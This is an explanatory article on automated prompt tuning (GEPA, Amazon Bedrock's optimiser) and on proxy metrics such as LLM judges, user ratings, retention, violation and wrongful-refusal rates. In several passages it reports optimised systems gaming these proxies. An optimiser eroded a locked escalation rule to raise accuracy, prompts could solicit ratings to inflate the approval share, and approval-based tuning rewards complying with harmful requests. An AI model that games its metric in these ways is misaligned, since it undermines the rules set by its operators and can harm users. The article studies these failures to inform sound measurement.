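# LLM Judges and Composite Telemetry Metrics in Automated Prompt Tuning

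## How automated prompt tuning uses a score

Automated prompt tuning is a way of improving an AI product by having a program rewrite the instructions the product gives to a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. The prompt is the part of the input that stays the same from one call to the next and sets out the model's role, the rules to follow and the form of the answer. Most companies that build on somebody else's model can change the prompt but not the model. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) cites studies in which the choice of examples in the prompt, their order and even the formatting substantially changed a model's performance.

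Improving a prompt by hand means reading outputs, guessing what went wrong, editing and trying again. A prompt optimiser is a program that automates this cycle. It proposes a changed prompt, tries it on a set of cases, computes a numerical score from the results and keeps the version that scores higher. The rule for computing the score is called the metric.

The metric is obvious for a multiple-choice test but not for an assistant that should be helpful and harmless, so the builder has to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality wanted. One proxy is the grade that another language model (an LLM judge) gives the reply. Another comes from telemetry, the records a running product keeps of its inputs, outputs, errors, costs and user behaviour. A composite metric combines several such signals into one score. The optimiser raises whatever score it is given, even if that score measures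 something other than the quality wanted.

### The objective

The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Prepare your input dataset* uses an electronics shop's assistant as an example. The prompt tells the model that it is a support agent and should give a helpful, accurate and concise reply. The shop's software adds product facts and a customer's question about how long the headphones' battery lasts and whether they work wired. A good answer is that the battery lasts up to 30 hours and the headphones work wired through the 3.5 mm jack.

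Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the optimisation problem for prompts and model weights together. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, restates it for the usual case, in which the weights stay fixed:

$$\Pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu\big(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m\big)\big]$$

- $\Phi$ is the system: one or more calls to a language model, plus the ordinary code that connects them.
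- $\Pi$ is the set of prompts in the system, and $\Theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The optimiser may change $\Pi$ only.
- $x$ is an input, here the product facts and the question. $m$ is whatever the scorer needs to do its work, such as a reference answer, a rubric (written criteria with a scale) or a set of software tests.
- $\mu$ is the metric. It takes the system's output together with $m$ and returns a number between 0 and 1.
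- $\mathcal{T}$ is the task distribution, meaning all the cases the system will meet, in the proportions in which it will meet them. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those cases, and $\arg\max$ picks the prompts for which that average is highest. Those prompts are $\Pi^{*}$.

A budget limits the search to $B$ rollouts, a rollout being one run of the system plus the scoring of its output.

Nobody has $\mathcal{T}$. What the optimiser has is a sample, and it computes a plain average over that. In the notation of Zhou and Cheng, for a prompt $p$ and a validation set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}$,

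$$V(p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}} s\big(f_p(x),y\big)$$

where $f_p(x)$ is the model's output under that prompt, $y$ the target and $s$ the score. With 100 pass-or-fail cases and a true pass rate of 80%, the standard error of this average is 4 percentage points, so it can't reliably separate two prompts that are 3 points apart. The optimiser also looks at many prompts and returns the one with the best average, which favours prompts that were lucky on those particular cases.

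Validation scores can overstate a tuned prompt's performance by enough to matter. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tuned prompts on five benchmarks and found a mean gain of 7.9 points on validation cases but 5.2 on held-out cases, which the optimiser never saw. They also counted answers that went from right to wrong after tuning, which an average hides when more answers go from wrong to right. In one of Chen's runs on AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the chosen prompt scored 80% on a validation sample of 15 problems and 48% on the test. A longer search doesn't fix this. When Chen tripled the number of rollouts on another mathematics benchmark, validation accuracy rose and held-out accuracy fell. That result rests on single runs, but it is what one would expect from picking the highest of a set of noisy scores.

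### GEPA step by step

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is the optimiser that most recent work compares against. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues describe, it keeps a pool of candidate prompts and uses a language model to revise them into new ones.

1. GEPA splits the cases into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a validation set, on which it compares candidates. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the sets held 150 and 300 cases, and the experimenters kept another 300 back for the final test. The pool starts with a single candidate, the original prompt, which GEPA scores on every validation case.
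2. It samples a candidate from the pool. If the system contains several prompts, it takes them in turn and works on one.
3. It runs the candidate on a minibatch of three cases from the feedback set and records what happened, including the model's reasoning and any tool calls.
4. A feedback function returns a number and a piece of text for each case. For HotpotQA the text lists the relevant documents that the system has yet to find. For a programming task it might be the compiler's error message.
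5. A language model (the "reflection" model) receives the current prompt, the records, the scores and the text, and writes a new prompt. Its standing instructions ask it to collect niche facts about the task, along with any general strategy that worked, and to put them into the prompt.
6. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three cases. If the average score has not improved, it discards the prompt.
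7. If the score has improved, GEPA adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.

The loop repeats until the budget runs out, and GEPA then returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. An optional step, Merge, combines two candidates from different branches of the family tree when each has improved a different part of the system.

Prompts grow much longer during tuning. The HotpotQA system started with a one-line instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. The tuned version is a page long and includes an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the entities in the question, a warning against paraphrasing the question, and worked examples.

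Most of the rollouts go to validation. Each admitted candidate on HotpotQA uses 300 rollouts for validation and six on the minibatch, so the experiment's 6,871 rollouts allow about twenty admissions at most. This is why the short test on three cases comes first. The test is a crude filter because, if the metric is pass or fail and the parent passed one case of three, the child needs only one more pass to get in, and a model whose answers vary slightly between runs will sometimes get that pass by chance.

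The method has hardly changed since. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday encounters between people and robots, ran GEPA with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the reflection model, which read three episodes at a time with the verdict on each criterion. The tuning helped a model that often left its replies unspoken, but not one that already used its speech tool properly. Under the scoring rule, a passed episode scores 1 and a failed one scores half the fraction of required criteria it met, so meeting four out of five gives 0.4.

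### A Pareto set of cases, not of goals

GEPA samples from a Pareto set of prompts in step 2, but by default it does not balance goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The term may mislead readers because in economics and engineering, a Pareto set contains the options that no other option beats on every goal at once.

GEPA records which candidates score highest on each validation case. A candidate that leads on at least one case can become a parent, unless another candidate makes it redundant, and its chance of selection grows with the number of cases on which it leads. Suppose prompt A answers nine of ten support questions correctly, and prompt B answers only the tenth, a question about returns that A gets wrong. B's average is much lower, but B can still become a parent because it leads on that question. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reconstructs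 a real run on mathematics problems in which this rule kept a candidate with a lower overall score eligible as a parent.

The rule seems to help. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.44 points with the rule, compared with 6.05 when the search always revised the current best prompt and 5.11 when it kept a shortlist of the top four.

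The discussion so far concerns diversity among cases scored with a single metric. If that metric combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one number, GEPA receives only the combined score. Users can track goals separately, but GEPA's guide, *Candidate Selection Strategies*, illustrates a problem with this using three candidates. A scores 0.95 on accuracy and 0.30 on speed, B scores 0.50 and 0.90, and C scores 0.80 and 0.70. Neither A nor B beats C on both goals, so C belongs in the Pareto set under the standard definition. But with one entry per goal, GEPA never selects C as a parent, because C has the top score on neither. The guide suggests tracking cases and goals together or writing a custom selector.

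### Where the metric acts

The metric enters this loop as a number, as text, and again as the final arbiter.

The score determines which revisions are kept after the minibatch test and which candidates are revised further, while the text feedback guides what the reflection model writes. If a judge repeatedly criticises replies for being too long, the next prompt will probably ask for short replies, whether or not customers mind long ones. The builder chooses how much text to provide. In DSPy, a software framework that includes GEPA, the fallback feedback is one sentence stating the score, so the reflection model has to infer the reason for it. Richer text seems to help. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), a study of what such optimisers learn from feedback, cites a finding by Lumer and colleagues that, when the judge is noisy, separate comments on each dimension generalise to new cases better than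 a single score does.

At the end, the tuner selects the candidate with the highest average metric score on the validation cases. Some users add a further check. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several cooperating models, adopts the tuned prompts only if they score higher than the originals on validation. This guards against a bad search but not against a bad metric, because the same metric is used to compare the tuned prompts with the originals.

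### Earlier optimisers, and who leads in late 2026

The idea of using a language model to search over prompts dates from 2022, when APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) gave a model some examples, had it generate instructions that could explain them, and kept the one that scored best. OPRO, from 2023, showed the model its past instructions with their scores and asked for a better one. TextGrad, from 2024, passed written criticism backwards through a system to the component at fault, an approach modelled on how neural networks learn. MIPROv2, also from 2024, used Bayesian statistics to search for good combinations of instructions and worked examples. On six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, Agrawal and colleagues reported average gains of 12.19 points for GEPA, 6.11 for TextGrad and 5.64 for MIPROv2.

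GEPA is still the leading method, but the size of its lead is now unclear. Chen reran the comparison with a deliberately simple control in the style of APE, which shows the model a few random examples, has it write prompts, tests them, and keeps the best. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the control tied GEPA at an average of 61.14 with less than half as many rollouts, while MIPROv2 averaged 56.85. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA, and the control did better on fact-checking and on following precise instructions.

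Newer methods report wins over GEPA, by margins I would call thin if the comparison weren't also uneven.

*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method from Amazon, reports a score of 64.44 on AIME-2025, compared with 59.33 for GEPA. The test has 30 problems, so the lead is about one and a half problems, and the paper takes GEPA's score from the original publication instead of rerunning it. When Chen reran GEPA on the same test and model, it scored 48.00, so differences between set-ups are evidently bigger than the lead. Zhou and Cheng's variants beat GEPA in seven of ten comparisons, but they count a win if either of two variants beats GEPA.

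Other optimisers search differently. SkillOpt makes small, budgeted edits to one document, whereas GEPA freely rewrites candidates from a pool. *Skill Issue* (2026) compares the two on coding tasks. *RLPE* (2026) trains a model to write prompts and uses GEPA and TextGrad as baselines. No optimiser performs best in every setting, and all of them depend on the score they receive.

### Where the score comes from

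A score can come from code, from an LLM judge or from users.

Code suits anything with a definite answer. A few lines can check whether a reply matches the reference, a program passes its tests, or the output is valid in a required format. For the headphones question, code could look for "30 hours" and "3.5 mm", but that check would fail a good reply that said "yes, just plug in the cable".

An LLM judge can handle that kind of variation because it receives the criteria in ordinary language and applies them to whatever the reply says. This doesn't establish how often its verdicts match people's. Judges come in several forms, which affect an optimiser differently. Suppose the assistant answers only "Up to 30 hours."

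- A judge giving a single score, say from 1 to 5, might award 3 for half an answer. The optimiser can average such scores and notice partial progress.
- A pass-or-fail judge would fail the reply. The verdict is easier to interpret, but a prompt that improves replies without getting them over the line gains nothing.
- A pairwise judge compares two replies and names the better one. This fits the question of whether a new prompt beats its parent, but yields no average until someone converts the verdicts into a win rate.

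Any of these can work with or without a reference answer. With one, the judge mainly checks for agreement. Without one, it has to infer from the product facts that a 3.5 mm jack means wired use. *Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* (2026) describes optimisers that need no references because they keep whichever revision a judge prefers in a pairwise comparison, and notes that these preferences can depend on the order of the two answers. The judge's own prompt can be tuned in the same loop. *PromptOps* (2026) feeds stored feedback records to GEPA and other optimisers to revise the judge's instructions.

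User signals are recorded actions that the builder treats as evidence of quality, such as a thumbs-up, an edit to a draft or a repeated question. They come from the people the product serves, but they cover only the replies those people saw.

### A judge of one's own on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models, offers prompt tuning as a product. AWS's launch post, *Amazon Bedrock introduces new advanced prompt optimization and migration tool*, lists three ways to score a prompt: the customer's own code, an LLM judge with the customer's rubric, or a few words of "steering criteria", such as "professional", that are added to a standard judge prompt. The service then tests, scores and rewrites the prompt in a loop. Amazon keeps most details of this loop private, but AWS's *How Advanced Prompt Optimization works* says the service reads the source text of the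 customer's scoring code, including comments, to work out what counts as good and why prompts fail. The text of the scoring code therefore also affects how the prompt is rewritten.

If a customer doesn't choose an evaluation method, the default judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose full prompt appears in AWS's *Define evaluation methods*. The judge grades accuracy, completeness and expression from 0 to 3, then combines the grades using weights it chooses for the task. Under expression, the prompt instructs the judge to prefer shorter answers and treat explanation as unnecessary unless the task specifies otherwise, and it marks this as the most important point. A customer who wants an assistant that explains things, but whose task doesn't specify this, would be tuning the prompt toward short answers without explanation.

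When a customer supplies a judge, the service keeps its own three dimensions and adds the customer's rubric as a fourth. It extracts the rubric's intent and converts it to the 0-to-3 scale. The new dimension has a recommended weight of 0.3 to 0.6 and takes priority where criteria conflict. At a weight of 0.3, a reply that scores zero on the customer's criterion and full marks on everything else still gets 2.1 out of 3. Customers who want to use only their own score have to write a scoring function in code. AWS asks that this function return 0.0 when it hits an error, so the optimiser receives the same score for a broken scorer as for a terrible reply.

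Customers can also mark parts of a prompt as off limits, such as a rule against disclosing internal prices. Acharya and colleagues tested whether locking a rule's wording also keeps the model following it. They added a rule to a sentiment-classification prompt requiring the model to escalate any text that mentioned films. Obeying the rule lowered accuracy, which was the metric. When the optimiser could edit the rule, it sacrificed the rule for accuracy, despite being instructed not to. Even when the rule was locked, compliance fell from 96.5% to 66.8% because the optimiser had changed the surrounding text.

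### From a log record to a test case

Someone first has to assemble the test cases, and production logs are the natural source. The electronics shop's log might contain the headphones question, the reply "Up to 30 hours.", and the customer's next message, "But can I use them wired?" In the format that AWS prescribes, this record becomes the following test case.

| In the log | In the test case |
|---|---|
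| Product facts | Input variable |
| Customer's question | Input variable |
| The old reply | Dropped, since each candidate prompt produces a new one |
| The customer's second message | No field for it |
| Response time | Dropped, since the service measures it afresh |
| (nothing) | Reference answer, which a member of staff writes |

The customer's sign that the answer was incomplete is the most informative item in the record, but it doesn't appear in the result. It can't serve as a score because it was a reaction to the old reply and isn't direct evidence about the new one. The member of staff can still use it to decide what the reference answer should include, and it can be a reason to pick this record out of thousands. But a test set made only of conversations that went wrong is a sample of $\mathcal{T}$'s failures, and a prompt that does best on it may do worse on the ordinary questions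 that customers only had to ask once.

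## What user signals in production logs measure

The customer's follow-up about wired headphones showed that a reply was inadequate, and a busy shop's logs hold thousands of such reactions. To use them as a metric, the builder has to turn them into a rate by choosing what to count, what to divide by and how long to wait for a reaction.

### From a quality to a fraction

A helpful reply gives the user what they needed, and a harmless reply doesn't injure anyone or help someone do so. Logs record neither quality, so companies substitute something that a person or a program can decide. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Meta, helpfulness meant what annotators preferred when they compared two replies, and safety meant the absence of violations that expert annotators would mark. Logs add a record of what ordinary users did after a reply.

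Measuring harmlessness requires at least two numbers, one for rule violations and one for unnecessary refusals, because a model that refuses every request never breaks a rule. The table gives a workable definition of each common measure and its confounder, the factor most likely to change the number when quality hasn't changed. The time windows are conventions, and slower tasks need longer ones.

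| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Time window | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Thumbs-up votes | All votes, or all replies | Same session | Who bothers to vote |
| Accepted output | Suggestions the user accepts | Suggestions on display | Seconds | When and how often suggestions appear |
| Edited output | Accepted drafts the user then changes | Accepted drafts | Until the user sends or saves | Personal taste, and users who don't check |
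| Repeated question | Replies after which the user asks the same thing again | All replies | Same conversation, or one day | Users who give up silently |
| Task completion | Tasks whose end state passes a check | Tasks begun | Until a set deadline | Difficulty of the tasks |
| Return visits | New users active in days 8–14 | All new users | Two weeks | Need and habit |
| Violation rate | Replies that break the written policy | A random sample of replies | One week | Mix of requests, and reviewers' errors |
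| Wrongful refusal rate | Refusals of requests the policy allows | Replies to allowed requests | One week | Where reviewers draw the line |
| User reports | Reports that reviewers uphold | All replies | 30 days, since reports arrive late | Willingness to report |

Averaging over only active users, rather than all users, can reverse a conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat characters in a live product, uses two measures of engagement. Breadth is based on whether each user engaged in each period, and depth is the average amount of engagement among those who did. Suppose 50 people send ten messages a day and another 50 send two, so depth is six. If a new prompt drives away all the light users, depth rises to ten. Breadth halves, but a builder who tracked only depth would see a large improvement.

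### What a standard log records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software keeps of its own running. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event for the result of an evaluation. The only field that is always required is the metric's name, such as "Relevance". Other fields hold a numerical score, a label such as "pass", an explanation, the reply's identifier, and the type of error if the evaluation failed. Because errors have their own field, a scorer that breaks doesn't have to return 0.0, which is what AWS asks for on Bedrock. The label makes the score clear, since a 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

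The event has no field that identifies the evaluator and none specific to user feedback. A team could store thumbs-up votes and an LLM judge's verdicts as the same kind of event, and would then be able to distinguish them only by the metric's name.

Other gaps matter more for prompt tuning. A conversation identifier links a question to its follow-up, but recording the messages is optional, partly because they often contain personal data. Without the messages, nobody can detect a repeated question. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the registry of all the fields, has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version, so a builder comparing two versions must record elsewhere which one produced a reply. The conventions are also still changing. The events page has the status "Development", the registry marks the evaluation fields as moved to a separate repository, and according to OpenTelemetry's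 *Moved*, the project no longer maintains the old overview page.

### Ratings and who gives them

Most users never vote, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 80% of which satisfy the user. 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up, and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. If a new prompt doubles the rate at which satisfied users vote and changes nothing else, the thumbs-up share of votes rises from 44% to 62%, even though satisfaction is still 80%.

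| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 160 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 100 |
| Positive share of votes | 44% | 62% |

In general, if $q$ is the true share of satisfied users and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users vote,

$$\text{positive share} = \frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}$$

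An analyst who assumed that voting rates were fixed would read the rise to 62% as an increase in satisfaction from 80% to 89%. A prompt that has the model end each answer with a cheerful request for a rating might cause this rise, and an optimiser that scores prompts on the positive share would keep that wording. Dividing each kind of vote by all answers helps a little, because it shows that the thumbs-down rate stays at 1% while the thumbs-up rate doubles. But a fall in the thumbs-down rate could mean either that fewer users are unhappy or that fewer unhappy users bother to vote.

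Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated the problem at larger scale. They took 20,000 model replies that GPT-4 had already graded, counted a grade of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfaction, and excluded about half because they fit no topic cluster. They then simulated voters whose likelihood of voting depended on the topic and on satisfaction, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. Satisfaction estimated from the votes was 26%, compared with a true rate of 62%.

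Giving more weight to topics where few people vote raised the estimate only to 38%, because dissatisfied users are over-represented among voters in every topic. The size of this bias can't be calculated from the votes alone, because each topic has two known counts (votes and positive votes) but three unknowns ($q$, $r_+$ and $r_-$). The best model in the study reached 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, by assuming typical voting rates in advance.

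That assumption favors the method because it puts $r_+$ at around 7%, the middle of the 2% to 12% range that the simulation used. Operators can't read such quantities off a feedback dashboard alone, though Morandi and Viswanathan argue that they can. In the example above, the dashboard shows 1.25 thumbs-down for each thumbs-up, but a dissatisfied user is five times as likely to vote as a satisfied one. Working out the second number from the first requires outside information, such as a survey of randomly chosen users that most of them answer.

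### Accepted and edited output

Acceptance avoids some of this trouble because developers respond to every suggestion, even if only by continuing to type. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, defines the acceptance rate as the fraction of displayed completions that the developer accepts, and reports a rate of 27%. The study found a link between such usage measures and developers' productivity or happiness, but includes a warning that acceptance might be an incomplete measure.

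Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared acceptance of AI suggestions with a direct measure of productivity in *The RealHumanEval*. They gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as they could, with either no AI help or help from one of several models that are now long out of date. Programmers without help took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Change in time per task (autocomplete and chat together) |
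|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | −64 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | +10 seconds |

Acceptance rates rank the two CodeLlama models in the wrong order, but the sample is small and the gap between 5% and 9% could easily be chance ($p = 0.19$). The comparison with GPT-3.5 is more reliable. Programmers accepted its suggestions three times as often as CodeLlama-34b's ($p < 0.001$), but the two models saved them about the same amount of time.

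Acceptance also depends on how the product presents suggestions. Participants were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion they had requested than one that appeared automatically, so an editor that showed suggestions only on request would have a far higher acceptance rate with the same model. Programmers also often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code remained unaltered after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b both scored higher than CodeLlama-7b on this measure, which agrees with the task times. For a product that drafts emails or support replies, the equivalent would be the share of drafts that users send with few changes.

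Acceptance is hard to predict from the text of a suggestion. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same accept-or-reject records to test automatic metrics, including LLM judges and combinations of metrics fitted to the data. The best reached a rank correlation of only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Some of the shortfall must come from flaws in the metrics, but acceptance also depends on things the code on the screen can't fully show, such as whether the programmer was in the middle of a thought.

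### Repeated questions and other replies

Chat users often reveal what they thought of an answer in their next message. Research on chat logs uses a scheme with one positive category, praise, and four negative ones: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for clarification. The headphones customer's second message is an example of asking for clarification.

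Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. Praise was rare, but feedback in general was common. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. These proportions describe only users who continued the conversation. Users who leave after one reply may have got the answer they needed or given up, and a repeated-question rate counts both outcomes as successes.

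Counting feedback automatically adds more error. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, label whole conversations. It caught 36% of the feedback messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged were actually feedback. At those rates, it would flag about 590 messages in a log with 1,000 feedback messages, about 230 of them wrongly. Current models presumably do better, but even the two human annotators didn't fully agree (their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70).

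*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a study of real programming chats, found that satisfaction declines as conversations lengthen and turn to fixing errors. Harder problems would produce the same pattern even if the model's quality stayed constant, so comparisons of repeated-question rates should use prompts that received the same mix of requests.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of feedback helps improve a model. Liu and colleagues found that giving a stronger model the content of users' complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They had also noticed that simply promoting replies that drew praise could make a model worse. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the feedback was good and the evaluation was flawed. They had models revise faulty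 answers from real conversations with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

Those percentages come from a judge model that checked whether the revision addressed the complaint, a test that favours a reviser that was given the complaint. On the real conversations, the judge agreed only weakly with human checkers (0.24 after correction for chance). In a more convincing second experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted known errors in good answers. The judge's agreement with people was 0.81 on this task, and feedback raised the small model's repair rate from 43% to 78%.

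Some genuine complaints don't belong in a shared prompt. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is describing their own diet. A model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used as a filter classified only 47.9% of the genuine feedback as applicable to everyone who asks the same question. For an optimiser like GEPA, the text of complaints that do apply to everyone may be more useful than their number, because the reflection model can use it to work out what to fix.

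### Satisfaction and task completion

Developers can compare user satisfaction directly with success when software can check the result. The electronics shop can look up whether a refund went through, but no database entry shows whether the answer about headphones was complete.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) made this comparison for customer-service agents in retail and air travel. A language model played the customer, and a program checked whether the agent had done what the task required, with help from a model in some retail cases. Three people then read 150 of the transcripts without knowing the outcomes and rated how satisfied the customer would be. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not help predict success. The raters' scores for clarity, respect, perceived helpfulness and whether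 the customer would return did not help either. The experimenters had also deliberately damaged some conversations, and of these, one cut off in the middle of the task received the highest human rating.

A judge model that saw the agent's actions and the customer's goal did better than one that saw only the conversation from the customer's side. Of the conversations the first judge approved, 20% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations it graded. The second judge was barely better than the base rate.

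In contrast to GAUGE, *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between users' satisfaction with voice assistants and the proportion of checkable steps that the assistants completed. There were exceptions between models. For example, one assistant completed more steps than another (64.1% versus 61.2%) but scored lower for satisfaction (4.27 versus 4.43 out of 6). Differences between the two studies could explain much of the gap. The voice tests gave credit for partial progress, whereas GAUGE scores a task as done or not done. The GAUGE raters were also reading about somebody else's task, so the outcome didn't affect them.

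Timing seems to matter for the same reason. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, simulated users rated the agent once when it reported back and again after checking the website. The probability that a randomly chosen successful task had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one was 0.62 for the first rating and 0.76 for the second (0.5 would be a coin toss). The second rating is also flawed, because some users had asked only for a draft or had asked to review things first. An agent that rightly stopped there left the website unchanged, and satisfaction in these cases fell to 1.86 out of 5.

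A thumbs-up given as soon as a reply appears mostly reflects how the reply reads. The builder of a support assistant that promises refunds would do better to ask users again after the refund is due.

### Return visits and Meta's regression

Companies value return visits because they cost the user something and are hard to fake. They are also slow, and no single reply causes them. Han and colleagues looked for a faster signal that would stand in for them in the Meta AI chatbot. They set three criteria:

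- The signal is available in sufficient quantity.
- It correlates with long-term satisfaction, for which they used retention.
- It is plainly positive or negative.

One signal used at Meta is the Love Reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's reply. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, but that is plenty at Meta's scale. Hearts are most common in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use one to end a conversation warmly.

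To check the second criterion, Han and colleagues ran a logistic regression of retention on first-day reactions. A user counted as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day. The model has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{retained})}{1-P(\text{retained})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \gamma^{\top} z$$

where $s$ is the user's first-day ratio for the reaction in question and $z$ holds control variables, including how many prompts the user sent that day and how often they generated images. A rise of 10 percentage points in $s$ multiplies the odds of retention by $e^{0.1\beta_1}$. This odds ratio was 1.08 for hearts, 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down, and all three were statistically significant.

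These effects are small. If 30% of users would otherwise return, an odds ratio of 1.08 raises that to 31.6%. A 10-point increase is also 100 times the signal's average of 0.1%. If the ratio means hearts per message, doubling the average rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would be associated with an increase of less than 0.1% in the odds of return.

The regression also doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring users back. Users chose whether to give hearts, so those who did may differ from the rest in ways that also affect whether they return. Suppose 1,000 users come for companionship, of whom 10% give a heart and 60% return, and 9,000 come to look things up, of whom 1% give a heart and 20% return. Suppose also that hearts are unrelated to returning within each group. In the combined data, 41% of heart-givers return, compared with 24% of the others, yet a prompt that got more hearts from the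 second group would leave its return rate at 20%. Controlling for the number of prompts would remove some of this difference but probably not all of it, because activity doesn't fully reflect why users visit or how warm they are.

Retention is itself a proxy. People come back out of habit, or because their employer pays for the product, and a customer whose headphones question got a full answer may have no reason to return for years. Better models don't reliably increase retention. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) describes an "eval-engagement gap", in which an update passes thorough offline tests but shows no benefit in a live experiment. Companies often can't keep some customers on the old model for long, so they release the update to everyone and compare engagement before and after. This comparison mixes the update's effect with that of other changes in the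 same month, such as a school holiday or a price change.

### Violations, refusals and reports

User reactions are least trustworthy on harm, because people who ask for something harmful are often pleased to get it. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these prompts, they saw users congratulating the model for not refusing improper requests. Han and colleagues found the same problem at Meta, where a model trained to predict heart reactions sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data for safety helped only slightly. Tuning a prompt on user approval alone would therefore give some reward for complying with requests the model should refuse.

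Someone other than the user has to measure the violation rate, usually reviewers or a judge model checking a sample of replies against a written policy. When violations are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the violations it catches. For example, if 100,000 replies contain 100 violations, a judge that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable replies will flag 1,089 replies. The measured rate is then 1.1%, while the true rate is 0.1%. A new prompt whose style happened to trigger fewer false alarms could halve the measured rate without preventing any violations. Human review of the flagged replies removes the false alarms but can't recover the ten violations the judge missed.

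*CharacterFlywheel* defines the wrongful refusal rate as the percentage of replies that incorrectly refuse to give a normal answer, and uses both an LLM judge and users to measure it. Because this definition divides by all replies, the rate also depends on how many people ask for forbidden things. Dividing by replies to allowed requests avoids this. In the logs that Liu and colleagues examined, refusals of any kind made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common among replies that drew negative feedback as among those that drew praise, so complaints are a poor way to find refusals.

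User reports reveal problems that policy writers didn't foresee, and one credible report of serious harm deserves attention even if few users report anything. But the report rate mainly reflects how easy the report button is to find. Reports also miss harm to people outside the conversation, such as the target of a threatening letter that the assistant helped write.

### How much data rare events need

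To compare two prompts on a signal, each of which goes to its own randomly chosen group of users (an "arm"), the number of replies needed per arm is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the signal's rates under the old and new prompts. 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a 10% relative improvement in a signal as rare as Meta's hearts, from 0.1% to 0.11%, takes about 1.6 million replies per arm. Detecting the same relative improvement in an acceptance rate of 27%, like Copilot's, takes about 4,400 per arm.

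The formula treats replies as independent, as Han and colleagues do in their significance test, but replies to the same person aren't independent. If each user receives ten replies and the correlation between one user's reactions is 0.05, the sample size required for hearts grows by a factor of 1.45, to about 2.4 million.

A prompt optimiser can't compare candidates using a signal this rare. GEPA tested each of its HotpotQA candidates on 300 validation cases, which would produce an average of 0.3 hearts at a rate of 0.1%. Real users would also have to see the output of every candidate, including the bad ones. Meta avoided this by scoring replies with its model that predicts hearts.

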